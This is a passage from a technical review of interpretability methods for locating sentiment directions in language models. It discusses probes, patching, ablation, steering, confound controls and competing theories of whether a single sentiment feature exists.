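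A more serious alternative explanation is that the direction represents danger in general rather than sentiment. A large overdose is unpleasant, but it also calls for urgent action, and the model may be about to produce a warning. Activation along a danger direction would therefore also change with the dose. Templates about harmless disappointments could distinguish danger from sentiment. If a child's test score falls from 95 to 35 out of 100, nobody is in danger, so activation should change along a sentiment direction but hardly at all along a danger direction.

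### From emotion to a positive–negative direction

Telling emotional texts from neutral ones is not the same task as telling positive texts from negative ones. Grief and ecstasy belong on the same side of the first division and on opposite sides of the second. Let $q$ again stand for emotional charge and $s$ for sentiment, and suppose all eight of Keeman's emotions are equally strong. Ecstasy, admiration and amazement each contribute $q + s$, while rage, terror, grief and loathing each contribute $q - s$. If vigilance contributes only $q$, the average emotional text minus the average neutral one is

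$$\frac{3(q+s) + 4(q-s) + q}{8} = q - \tfrac{1}{8}s$$

This task measures almost only emotional charge, so a model could support a perfect score without representing whether the situation was good or bad.

The eight-emotion probes are more relevant, since they have to separate grief from ecstasy. But an overall AUROC does not show which emotions they confuse. If most of the mistakes are between grief and rage, the models may distinguish positive from negative situations better than the scores suggest. Mistakes between terror and amazement would suggest that the models confuse negative situations with positive ones.

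*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) warns that fitting a single direction to positive and negative labels mixes valence with arousal. This happens only if the texts on one side are more intense than those on the other. The paper instead builds a valence direction from about nine emotion categories and some 450 sentences without positive or negative labels.

Directions built from emotions partly overlap with ordinary sentiment directions. Across both models and both datasets, the eight emotion directions of Khan and colleagues covered 41 to 67 per cent of the squared length of the sentiment direction, compared with about 1 per cent or less for random spaces of the same size. The overlap is far too large to be due to chance, but a third or more of the sentiment direction lies outside the emotion space. Success with an emotion vector therefore does not validate the whole of a direction obtained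 by swapping "great" and "terrible".

Neither Keeman nor Sofroniew and colleagues tested a direction from word substitutions on implied sentiment. The closest result is in the last column of the AUROC table, which covers probes that Keeman trained on texts with emotion words and tested on vignettes. These probes scored between 0.81 and 0.94, so a good deal of what they learned carried over, but they put three to six times as many pairs in the wrong order as probes trained on vignettes. This suggests that they relied partly on the emotion words, although the two kinds of text also differ in author and style.

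Transfer in the other direction was better, at 0.92 to 0.96. Keeman takes this as a sign that the vignettes give a purer emotion signal. It may also mean that texts with explicit emotion words are easier to classify, whatever the probe was trained on.

Someone who already has a direction from the movie-review adjectives could test it on the larger battery without writing new texts, by checking whether admiration and amazement score above rage and grief. These emotions make a useful test because VADER's word ratings rank them in the opposite order. Venkatesh uses a sentence with the same kind of conflict, in which biopsy results "came back positive" and the patient needs further treatment. A second probe, trained on some of the vignettes and tested on topics absent from its training data, would help interpret a failure. If that probe succeeds where the movie-review direction fails, the activations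 contain information about implied sentiment that the word substitutions did not capture. If both fail, the model may not represent implied sentiment at that layer, so the word pairs may not be at fault.

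## Whether the model uses the direction, and what the direction contains

A probe can pass every test on negation, sarcasm and implied sentiment while depending on information that doesn't affect the model's next-word predictions. *Nine Emotion Centroids* warns that a direction that predicts sentiment may be correlated with it without causing the model's sentiment behaviour. To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it and measure the effect on the output.

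Sentiment directions pass this kind of test fairly often. But a direction that mixes sentiment with a confound can also change the output, so passing does not show that the direction contains only sentiment.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Directional patching needs two texts, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the model on the negative text and records the projection of its activation onto the direction. Then the researcher runs the model on the positive text and, at the same layer and token, swaps in the recorded projection. If $h$ is the activation for the positive text and $h^-$ the one for the negative text, the new activation is

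$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d + (h^- \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

The later layers continue from $h'$, and the researcher checks whether the model now predicts a negative continuation.

Ablation needs only one text. It removes the component along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

A common variant, mean ablation, replaces the component with its average over a dataset, which keeps the activation closer to its usual range. Ablating a subspace means removing the components along several perpendicular directions at once. Steering adds $\alpha \hat d$ to the activation regardless of the text.

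The table shows all three applied to the two-dimensional example from the start, where $\hat d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation for a positive text is $(3, 1)$, and the activation for a negative text is $(-2, -1)$.

| Change to the positive text | New activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Patching from the negative text | (0.24, −2.68) | −2.0 |
| Ablation | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
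| Steering with $\alpha = -2$ | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 |

In every row, the component at right angles to the direction keeps its original value of 1.8.

Patching tests whether the information along the direction is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the model does worse without it. An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, the model may have a second copy of the information or another way to compute the answer.

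Steering can push activations far outside their normal range, where almost any direction has some effect. In experiments with strategic games, *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) steered the model strongly enough to reverse its decision in 78 to 99 per cent of cases. A random direction of the same length reversed the decision in 10 to 30 per cent.

### Real film reviews

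The best-known causal tests of a sentiment direction date from 2023 and 2024. Tigges and colleagues found their directions with the movie-review template, then patched activations along those directions in phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only phrases that a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters classified correctly, and made 460 pairs in which both phrases had the same number of tokens. They added "Review Sentiment:" after each phrase and compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word.

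The last column of the table shows how far patching moved the gap between the two scores. A shift of 100 per cent reverses the gap completely, so a shift of 50 per cent reduces it to zero.

| Direction | Predictions reversed | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to change the output | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Difference in means | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 14.8% | 22.1% |
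| First principal component | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The second row is the most relevant to word substitution. On real reviews, the difference in means closed a little over half of the gap in scores on average but reversed only about one prediction in six, compared with 81.8 per cent on the template with new adjectives. The direction may be partly specific to the template, or predictions on real reviews may be harder to reverse by changing one layer. The trained direction also fell from 100 per cent to 53.5 per cent on the reviews, so the difficulty of the reviews probably explains some of the drop.

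Tigges and colleagues also ablated the trained direction in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used Treebank sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Mean ablation at every token and in every layer reduced accuracy to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent. On longer reviews from the Internet Movie Database, ablating the trained direction reduced accuracy from 100 to 57 per cent.

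Ablating the direction only at commas reduced accuracy to 82 per cent. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have copied sentiment there from earlier words. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation had almost the same effect, reducing accuracy to 81 per cent, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that one direction.

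The model relied more on punctuation when the sentiment was further away. In short stories about characters who love or hate parties, Tigges and colleagues compared the effects of patching each statement of that feeling and patching the full stop after it. Patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the statement when nothing separated the statement from the rest of the story, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

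These results are good evidence that the direction doesn't only detect the current word. They are weaker evidence that it represents the sentiment of the sentence, since the activations at the comma could store a running total of positive and negative words. To help distinguish these possibilities, the researchers could measure whether the direction's reading is positive or negative at the comma in "The soup was not bad, so we stayed", and then ablate the direction there.

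### Directions trained for their effect

The trained direction in these tests comes from distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it in pairs of positive and negative prompts changes the output as much as possible. Such a direction unsurprisingly works better than a difference in means, which is computed without using the output.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that training for an effect can produce a direction that the model does not normally use. In an invented example, an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, but the later layers ignore it. They use only the second, which is always 0. Replacing the whole positive activation, $(1, 0)$, with the negative one, $(-1, 0)$, therefore has no effect on the output.

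Now patch along $\hat d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projection of the positive text is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and that of the negative text is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which gives

$$h' = (1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,\hat d = (0, -1)$$

The second number has changed from 0 to −1, so the output changes. Patching has used information that the model does not use to activate a normally dormant pathway. The size of the change does not reveal this, because the patch, with a length of 1.41, is shorter than the natural difference between the two texts, which is 2.

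One check is to compare the effect of patching along the direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from the earlier work in which patching along one direction reduced the gap between two answers by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole activation at the same place did not reduce it (−8 per cent). Passing this check is not proof, because the paper also gives an example of a misleading direction that has exactly the same effect as patching the whole activation.

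Tigges and colleagues warn that their trained direction might overfit or push activations outside their usual range. Their results show a hint of overfitting. When they trained a subspace of two or three dimensions, the effect on the template scores stayed the same, but the share of reversed predictions on real reviews fell from 53.5 per cent with one dimension to 49.0 per cent with two and 39.4 per cent with three. More encouragingly, the sentiment direction did not have a larger effect than the full activations when they patched the attention heads that perform the template task in the smallest GPT-2 model, at the adjective and the verb. Patching along the sentiment direction alone reversed 58.3 per cent of the predictions, and patching along all directions reversed 97 per cent.

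Directions for reading a feature and directions for changing the output also differ in tasks other than film reviews. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared six methods on ten models and 15 tasks, including positive and negative emotion. The mean difference between activations was best at detecting a feature. Averaging gradients, which measure how the model's prediction error would respond to a small change in the activation, worked better for changing the output. With a suitable layer, a direction from activation gradients had about twice the effect of the ordinary mean difference.

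Position may explain part of this. The activations for "great" and "terrible" differ only after the model processes the word, and an intervention must act before the model answers. A direction built from gradients reflects whatever changes the answer, which need not be sentiment.

### Matching the size of the change

A large change to an activation can lower accuracy regardless of what information it removes. If removing a sentiment direction lowers accuracy more than removing a random one, this may be because it removes more of the activation.

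Khan and colleagues show that an unmatched comparison can be misleading. Their eight emotion directions for the two Qwen2.5 models span a seven-dimensional subspace, which they removed from the activations for tweets and film reviews. For comparison, they removed random seven-dimensional subspaces instead. All figures in the table are for the uncleaned emotion directions, and losses are in percentage points.

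| Measure | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on tweets, full emotion subspace | 9.33 | 9.67 |
| Loss on tweets, full random subspace | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Share of squared length changed, emotion subspace | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Share of squared length changed, random subspace | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Extra loss on tweets at matched size | 2.39 | 1.10 |
| Extra loss on film reviews at matched size | 0.66 | 0.57 |

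Before matching, removing the emotion subspace looks 12 to 21 times as damaging as removing a random one, but it also changes 6 to 23 times as much of the activation's squared length. A random subspace contains little of any activation. In the smaller model, activations have 896 dimensions, so a random seven-dimensional subspace contains about 7/896 of the squared length, or 0.78 per cent. Emotion directions come from real activations, so they are more likely to lie where activations are large.

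Khan and colleagues therefore removed only a fraction $\beta$ of the emotion component, chosen for each text so that the change had the same squared length as the random removal. The squared length grows with $\beta^2$, so using the average figures in the table, $\beta$ would be about 0.41 for the smaller model and 0.21 for the larger one.

At matched size, removing the emotion component still reduced accuracy on tweets more. The extra losses, averaged over 50 random subspaces, were 2.39 and 1.10 points, or about 14 and 7 tweets out of 600. The study made eight comparisons across the raw and cleaned directions, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. Khan and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values. After correction, the tweet results were significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.002 and 0.042,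 but the film review results were not, at 0.30 and 0.11.

The result for the larger model on tweets is fragile. A second correction gave a range from −0.25 to 2.31 points, which includes zero. The researchers had also already looked at this sample of tweets, and describe the analysis as exploratory.

Matching makes the comparison fairer but also weakens the intervention, because most of the emotion component stays in place. A researcher could instead remove the full emotion component and enlarge the random subspace until the sizes match, which would take about 42 and 166 random dimensions in these models. In both versions of the test, random directions make an easy comparison even at equal size, because real texts hardly differ along most of them. Khan and colleagues call for controls that follow the data more closely.

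### Why a random direction is the wrong control

Suppose that a word-substitution direction is a mixture of sentiment and one confound, at right angles to each other:

$$\hat d = 0.8\,\hat s + 0.6\,\hat c$$

Let $g_s$ be the change in the output when the activation moves one unit along sentiment, and $g_c$ the change when it moves one unit along the confound. If the effects add, steering one unit along $\hat d$ changes the output by

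$$0.8\,g_s + 0.6\,g_c$$

A single measurement of this sum cannot determine its two parts. The table shows three invented models in which the mixed direction has the same effect.

| Effect of one unit along | Model uses only sentiment | Model uses both | Model uses only the confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixed direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random direction | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| The confound direction | 0 | 1 | 1.67 |
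| The direction with the confound removed | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The random control gives the same result for all three models, since a random direction is nearly at right angles to both sentiment and the confound. It rules out that any change of that size to the activations would have changed the output, but not that the confound caused the whole effect. A direction built from the suspected confound distinguishes the three models. Multiplying that direction's effect by its cosine with the mixed direction also estimates the confound's share of the effect, as 0, 0.6 and 1 for the three models.

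For word sentiment, such a control can come from the crossed dataset of "good", "bad" and their negations. Subtracting the average of "bad" and "not bad" from the average of "good" and "not good" cancels the sentence sentiment and the "not", leaving only the sentiment of the adjective. For word frequency, the control could be the difference between common and rare neutral words. For dominance, it could be the difference between dominant and submissive words that are equally pleasant, such as "dictator" and "depressed", which are both negative. Each control should act at the same layer and token as the sentiment direction, and change the activations by the same amount.

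More elaborate random controls do not rule out a confound. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of equal length, with vectors computed from the same examples after shuffling the labels, and with vectors that disrupted the output on unrelated prompts to the same degree. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, and all three controls had effects near zero. However, after the labels are shuffled, the two groups no longer differ in either the feature or the confound, so this control cannot separate their effects. The paper cautions that its results do not show that a direction is the only representation of a behaviour.

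*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports vectors that beat random directions but still depended on a confound. After subtracting the effects of random vectors of equal length, the study found an average effect of 4.94 standardised units with the original assignment of labels to answers and 0.00 with the assignment reversed. A vector for the answer's meaning alone should have worked equally well both times, and one for the label alone should have had the opposite effect after the reversal. The average of zero suggests that meaning and label contributed about equally and cancelled out when the assignment was reversed. Random controls could not have revealed this, because the vectors easily beat them under the original assignment.

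Random directions are still useful for measuring how sensitive a model is to disturbance, if researchers test enough of them. In the steering experiments of Khan and colleagues, the strongest of 50 random directions had three to five times the effect of the typical one. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction as a control when steering an OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events. At two of the higher strengths, the random direction alone reduced the measured share by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. A different random direction might have caused no change, or an increase.

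Ablation has a further control that deals with the contents of a direction. Elazar and colleagues introduced the removal test for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out its logic in four questions:

1. Do the activations contain the information?
2. Does the model do worse without it?
3. Does the model do worse than after losing the same amount of random information?
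4. Does giving the information back restore performance?

To test whether a direction mixes sentiment with other information, a researcher can ablate it, give the model the correct sentiment labels, and see whether its performance recovers. If it does not, the ablation probably removed something else that the model needed. The test works best on a task that needs more than sentiment, because in sentiment classification the labels already contain the answer.

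A confound control can fail to change the output even though the sentiment direction contains the confound. In the first model in the table, the output does not depend on the confound, but a probe that uses the mixed direction would still give wrong readings whenever the confound changed. Causal tests cannot detect a confound that does not affect the output, so researchers have to examine the direction itself to find one.

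### The components of a sentiment probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced probe scores back to their sources in the model. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder except that its components rebuild part of each layer's computation instead of an activation. They then calculated how much each component contributed to the probe's score for a particular text. Earlier work of this kind usually traced the model's choice of next word.

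The sentiment probe was the difference between the mean last-token activations for positive and negative sentences, computed from several thousand film-review sentences. Palit and colleagues examined it at layer 21 of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, where it was 80.1 per cent accurate. The most informative component appeared in 87 of 100 texts and responded almost identically to positive and negative reviews. The researchers conclude that this component detects the style of film reviews rather than their sentiment.

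A component that responds equally to both sides of the contrast can still affect a sentiment probe. It cancels in the difference in means, but the final direction can overlap with it by accident, and then it adds roughly the same amount to the score of every film review. This does no harm when the probe is used to compare reviews, but it could cause errors when the probe is moved from reviews to, say, emails, because all the scores would shift.

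Two other components were more closely related to sentiment. One responded to superlatives and words of strong praise, but also to the same words in proper names. The other responded to expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion, and was more active in negative texts. Neither responds to sentiment itself, although a probe could classify many reviews by combining them.

The descriptions of these components are interpretations, and one is doubtful. The supposed film-review component is also one of the two main components of the toxicity probe, where Palit and colleagues describe it as responding to expletives and slurs. It might respond to both film reviews and offensive words, or to something broader, such as informal or emphatic language. Testing it on polite film reviews and on insults unrelated to films would help distinguish these possibilities.

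The list of components also leaves most of the variation in the probe's scores unexplained. Palit and colleagues predicted the scores from the presence or absence of 100 components in 100 texts, which accounted for 23 per cent of the variation at the best layer and 8 per cent at layer 21. They suggest that the sentiment of a review depends on negation, metaphor and other features of the whole sentence, which a list of components misses. The ranking of individual components is also uncertain, because there were as many components as texts.

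### Removing the components

Palit and colleagues then removed the components that contributed to the probe's score but not to the model's choice of next word. They did this for four concepts in the Gemma model and in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using 50 texts for each concept.

| Model and probe | Score before | Score after | Next words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.31 | −12.11 | 0% |
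| Gemma, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 | 0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.44 | −16.39 | 0% |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 | 25% |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 | 0% |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0% |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0% |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0% |

The next word stayed the same in every case except truthfulness in Gemma. The scores fell in five of the eight cases, rose in two and did not change in one. For sentiment in Llama, Palit and colleagues explain the rise as a negative score shrinking towards zero, but the score became positive and ended about five times as far from zero as it started. That probe was only 63 per cent accurate, so only Gemma gives a clear result for sentiment.

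In Gemma, the researchers reduced the sentiment score by 40 points without changing a single next word, which should be hard if the sentiment direction mostly reflects the coming word. But the experiment's design favours this result, because they removed only components that did not appear in their trace of the next word. When they removed the components common to the sentiment and next-word traces, the sentiment score fell from 28.31 to 0.57 and 30 per cent of the next words changed, so part of the sentiment signal overlaps with the computation of the next word.

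The unchanged words do not contradict the large effects that Tigges and colleagues found by ablation. In their test, the next word had to be a verdict on the review. After an ordinary review sentence, the most likely next word may be much the same whether the review is good or bad, so a model could not use sentiment at that point but still use it later. Removing the same components while the model processes texts that end in "Review Sentiment:" would show whether it needs them to judge the review.

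None of these studies split a direction obtained from word substitutions into components. A researcher could do so and measure each component's average response to "good", "not bad", "bad" and "not good". A component for word sentiment would respond similarly to "good" and "not good", while one for sentence sentiment would respond similarly to "good" and "not bad". Removing each group of components in turn, with changes of equal size, would then show which group produces the direction's effect on the output.

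## Whether there is one sentiment feature to isolate

A researcher can isolate a model's sentiment feature only if the model has a single such feature. Matched word lists and crossed datasets remove other differences from a contrast, but the difference that remains may still involve several features. The model could represent sentiment with one direction that runs from negative to positive, with separate directions for positive and negative sentiment, or with many narrower features, such as admiration for an actor and disgust at a meal, which are averaged together in the contrast.

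### One direction or two

Tigges and colleagues considered whether they had found a single two-ended direction or only the difference between a positive direction and a negative one. They concluded that the distinction is "not well-defined", because they had also found the direction for emotionally charged words. Let $x$ be that direction and $y$ the sentiment direction. Positive sentiment $p$ and negative sentiment $n$ are then

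$$p = x + y, \qquad n = x - y$$

Someone who starts with the positive and negative directions can recover the other two just as easily:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + n), \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - n)$$

The table describes four invented texts both ways.

| Text | Amount of $x$ | Amount of $y$ | Amount of $p$ | Amount of $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mildly negative | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
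| Bittersweet | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns contain the same information as the last two, just as a position on a map can be given in terms of north and east or in terms of north-east and south-east. Projecting activations onto directions therefore cannot show which description is right.

It is still unclear whether one number is enough to represent sentiment. The bittersweet text and the neutral text both have a sentiment of 0, so a researcher who measures only $y$ cannot tell them apart. The movie-review prompts do not test this distinction because they contain only positive and negative words. Patching a trained two-dimensional subspace had much the same effect on the template scores as patching a single direction. But swapping a positive prompt for an equally strong negative one changes only $y$, not $x$, so the second dimension would have had almost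 no effect in this test even if the model relies on it elsewhere.

The algebra also applies to one layer at a time. Venkatesh found that bad news had its largest effect on the next word at an earlier layer than good news did. If this is right, some layers may contain a negative direction but not yet a positive one. Separate directions would describe those layers more simply, though other descriptions are possible.

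### A family of narrower features

In the same discussion, Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or merely the first principal component of the directions that the model uses for different sentiment tasks. This doubt is more serious, because such a component would pass many tests without being a feature of the model.

Suppose the model uses $m$ directions of length 1, one for films, one for food, one for people and so on, and that any two of them have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The direction closest to all of them has a cosine with each one of

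$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

With three directions and $\rho = 0.5$, the cosine between each task's direction and the common direction is 0.82. Patching along the common direction would affect all three tasks, even though the model uses it for none of them. Adding more tasks lowers the cosine only slowly, towards 0.71.

If a model has more than one sentiment feature, we would expect only partial transfer between datasets. The difference in means did have a much weaker effect on real reviews than on the template, but this could also be because the reviews are harder. Both datasets are about films, so neither could reveal a separate direction for food.

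Tigges and colleagues also suspect that their feature could "split" into more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues saw this in 2023 with sparse autoencoders. When they allowed more latents, several narrow ones replaced a single broad one. The number of sentiment features may therefore depend partly on how finely a researcher divides them. The components that Palit and colleagues found in their sentiment probe, one for superlatives and one for regret and suspicion, look more like distinct but related features than copies of one feature.

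If a model has a family of sentiment features, a direction found by word substitution is a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on the word list. This average may be useful, but it is partly the researcher's creation. Yetman reasonably suggests that a representation should help to explain a model's behaviour across a range of tasks, as a map of Toronto helps its owner to travel between any two points in the city. By this standard, a direction that affects only the model's judgements of films represents something narrower than sentiment.

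### Agreement between extraction methods

The main evidence in the movie-review study for a single sentiment direction is that five methods produced similar directions. The table shows the cosine similarities between these directions in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model.

| | Difference in means | Logistic regression | First principal component | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.991 | | | |
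| First principal component | 0.946 | 0.902 | | |
| K-means | 0.831 | 0.794 | 0.880 | |
| Direction trained for patching | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.799 | 0.726 |

A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.024 with any of the five sentiment directions. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five approximate one direction. This is easy to accept for the difference in means and logistic regression, whose directions are 8 degrees apart. But the lowest cosine between any two of the five is 0.726, an angle of 43 degrees. Two directions at that angle share only about 53 per cent of their squared length, so at least one of them must differ substantially from the common direction.

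The methods differ enough that a researcher would probably have noticed if a direction reflected a quirk of one method. K-means and the first principal component use no sentiment labels, so their agreement with the others means that the division between positive and negative adjectives is also the largest source of variation among the activations. The trained direction depends on the model's output, which the other four methods don't use.

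But all five methods started from the same adjectives, so they would share any confound in the word list. Suppose the positive adjectives are also more common than the negative ones, the sentiment difference has length 2, and the frequency difference has length 1 and is at right angles to it. All five methods could then return the same mixture of the two, with a cosine of 1 between any pair, and each would still be about 27 degrees away from sentiment.

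Changing the dataset is a harder test than changing the method. Braun and colleagues found that a new type of prompt sometimes produced a nearly perpendicular vector for the same behaviour. For sentiment, the most informative test would compare directions from datasets with different confounds, such as film adjectives, negated phrases and stories without sentiment words.

### What pairs must satisfy for a concept to be recoverable

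There is some theory about when pairs of texts reveal a concept. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat a text as the product of hidden concepts, such as tense, topic and sentiment, each with a fixed set of possible values. They argue that the activation from which a model predicts the next token is approximately a weighted sum of log-probabilities:

$$f \approx \sum_i \sum_v a_{i,v}\,\log P(z_i = v \mid \text{text}) + b$$

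Here $z_i$ is a concept, $v$ is one of its values, $a_{i,v}$ is the vector for that value, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose that sentiment has two values, and that the first text in a pair is positive with a probability of 99 per cent and the second is negative with the same probability. If no other concept changes, the difference between the two activations is

$$(\log 0.99 - \log 0.01)(a_{\text{pos}} - a_{\text{neg}}) \approx 4.6\,(a_{\text{pos}} - a_{\text{neg}})$$

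Every pair that differs only in sentiment gives a multiple of the same vector, so a single pair would be enough to find it. If a pair also changes dominance, the vector it gives includes a second term.

Liu and colleagues also argue that a linear classifier can separate two texts that differ in one concept and recover the probability of each value of that concept. A linear classifier can separate any two different points, so the first claim is trivial. The claim about probabilities is more valuable, but it depends on the conditions in the table.

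| Condition | In plain terms | With word substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | The two texts differ in one concept only | "Great" and "terrible" differ in other ways, often including dominance |
| Sufficiency | The text leaves almost no doubt about any concept | "I thought this movie was tragic" could describe a sad film or a bad one |
| Regularity | Any two possible next tokens suggest nearly the same concepts | As next tokens, "great" and "terrible" suggest opposite sentiments |
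| Diversity | The output vectors of the possible next tokens span the whole activation space | The choice of pairs makes no difference |

Word substitutions break the first condition. The regularity condition is also hard to satisfy for sentiment, whichever pairs are used. If the next token "great" implies positive sentiment 90 per cent of the time and "terrible" does so 10 per cent of the time, the two distributions over concepts differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem requires this difference to be close to 0 for any two tokens. The proof also has a gap, because it relies on every unlikely combination of concept values having some minimum probability but establishes this for only one.

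To test sufficiency, Liu and colleagues trained probes on 27 existing sets of word pairs and measured the uncertainty of the probes' predictions. In Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, the uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits, which corresponds to about 98 per cent confidence. This is weak support, because a probe that had learned a confound could make equally confident predictions. The theory also concerns the last layer, whereas researchers usually take sentiment directions from earlier layers.

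None of the 27 sets is about sentiment. One of them, labelled as going from frequent to infrequent words, has "bad" and "terrible" as its example. But "terrible" is also more intense and more negative than "bad", so the pair could just as well illustrate intensity or sentiment.

To cover more concepts, Liu and colleagues added 23 sets of 50 word pairs and report controlling for part of speech, word structure, frequency and other factors. The sentiment sets include the pairs "happy" and "sad", "amazing" and "average", and "terrible" and "ordinary". Each pair is supposed to differ in one concept, but some clearly differ in more, such as "idiot" and "friend" for toxic to polite, and "doctor" and "wizard" for real to fictional. "Happy" and "sad" are a better match, although Liu and colleagues do not list dominance or arousal among their controls. They acknowledge that clean pairs are hard to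 construct, even for human annotators.

The list of concepts is an assumption of the theory, not a result. The added sets treat positive against negative, positive against neutral and negative against neutral as three concepts. If the neutral words are alike, subtracting the third contrast from the second gives the first:

$$(a_{\text{pos}} - a_{\text{neu}}) - (a_{\text{neg}} - a_{\text{neu}}) = a_{\text{pos}} - a_{\text{neg}}$$

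The three concepts lie in a single plane, much like the one containing charge and sentiment. Other sets cover narrower contrasts, such as friendly versus hostile and praise versus blame. A proof that clean pairs recover a listed concept does not establish whether the list should contain one sentiment concept or several.

A linear probe was 92.3 per cent accurate on an artificial dataset with five two-valued concepts, where the pairs were clean by construction, a condition that no set of English sentences will meet. Liu and colleagues say that recovering each concept uniquely without pairs would take further assumptions, and that it is unclear whether language models satisfy them.

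### Contrastive and random directions

Another approach is to look for directions that the model processes differently from others. Small changes to an activation usually have little effect on later layers, but the effect grows once the change is large enough. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used this pattern to compare directions in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They rotated activations in an early layer towards a direction, without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the model had changed by more than a set amount. They repeated this for mixtures of two directions.

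Let $u$ and $v$ be the sizes of the change along the two directions, each divided by the size that reaches the threshold by itself. The mixtures that just reach the threshold roughly follow

$$u^k + v^k = 1$$

If $k = 2$, only the overall size of the change matters. If $k$ is larger, a mixture has to be larger than a change along either direction alone, so the model is especially sensitive to the two original directions. An equal mixture has to be $\sqrt{2}\cdot 2^{-1/k}$ times as large. The last column of the table gives the resulting increase.

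| Type of direction | Mean $k$ (95% interval) | Extra size for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Optimised for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

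The effect is small but consistent. The mean for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models and under many changes to the procedure. It fell steadily towards 2 as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the directions towards random ones. This is good evidence that directions found with contrastive pairs matter in the model's computation.

The average is not evidence about what those directions mean. The closest control averages 30 differences between randomly paired texts, so it has no consistent content. Pairs in which one side always had the more common words would have consistent content without differing in sentiment, and they might also give a value above 2. Sentiment is only one of the 33 contrastive directions in the study, and 19 of the others are for natural or programming languages, so the average is weak evidence about sentiment in particular.

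Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested a small artificial network whose true features they knew. Those features gave values of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the features gave 2.3 to 2.6, which is close to the result for contrastive directions in real models. If the comparison held, about a third of a typical contrastive direction's squared length would come from something other than the feature. But the artificial network has two layers and works quite differently from a language model, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact values.

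The method might help decide between one sentiment direction and two, because it depends on how later layers respond and not just on which plane the activations occupy. A researcher could measure $k$ with the positive and negative directions as the two axes, and again with the charge and sentiment directions. If the model treats positive and negative sentiment as separate features, $k$ should be above 2 for the first pair and below 2 for the second, provided the directions in each pair are nearly perpendicular and similarly sensitive. A high $k$ would not be enough by itself, because in preliminary searches for directions with a high $k$, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

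### When a correlate is good enough

A probe meant to detect a feature $z$ may instead detect $z^*$, a different feature that usually accompanies it. Yetman discusses this problem for truth, in connection with Levinstein and Herrmann's probes that failed on negated statements. For sentiment, $z$ could be the sentiment of the sentence and $z^*$ the sentiment of its words.

Yetman defends such probes on the ground that "Not all correlations are spurious", and compares them with vision. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects. The amount of information that $z^*$ carries about $z$ is the reduction in uncertainty,

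$$I(z, z^*) = H(z) - H(z \mid z^*)$$

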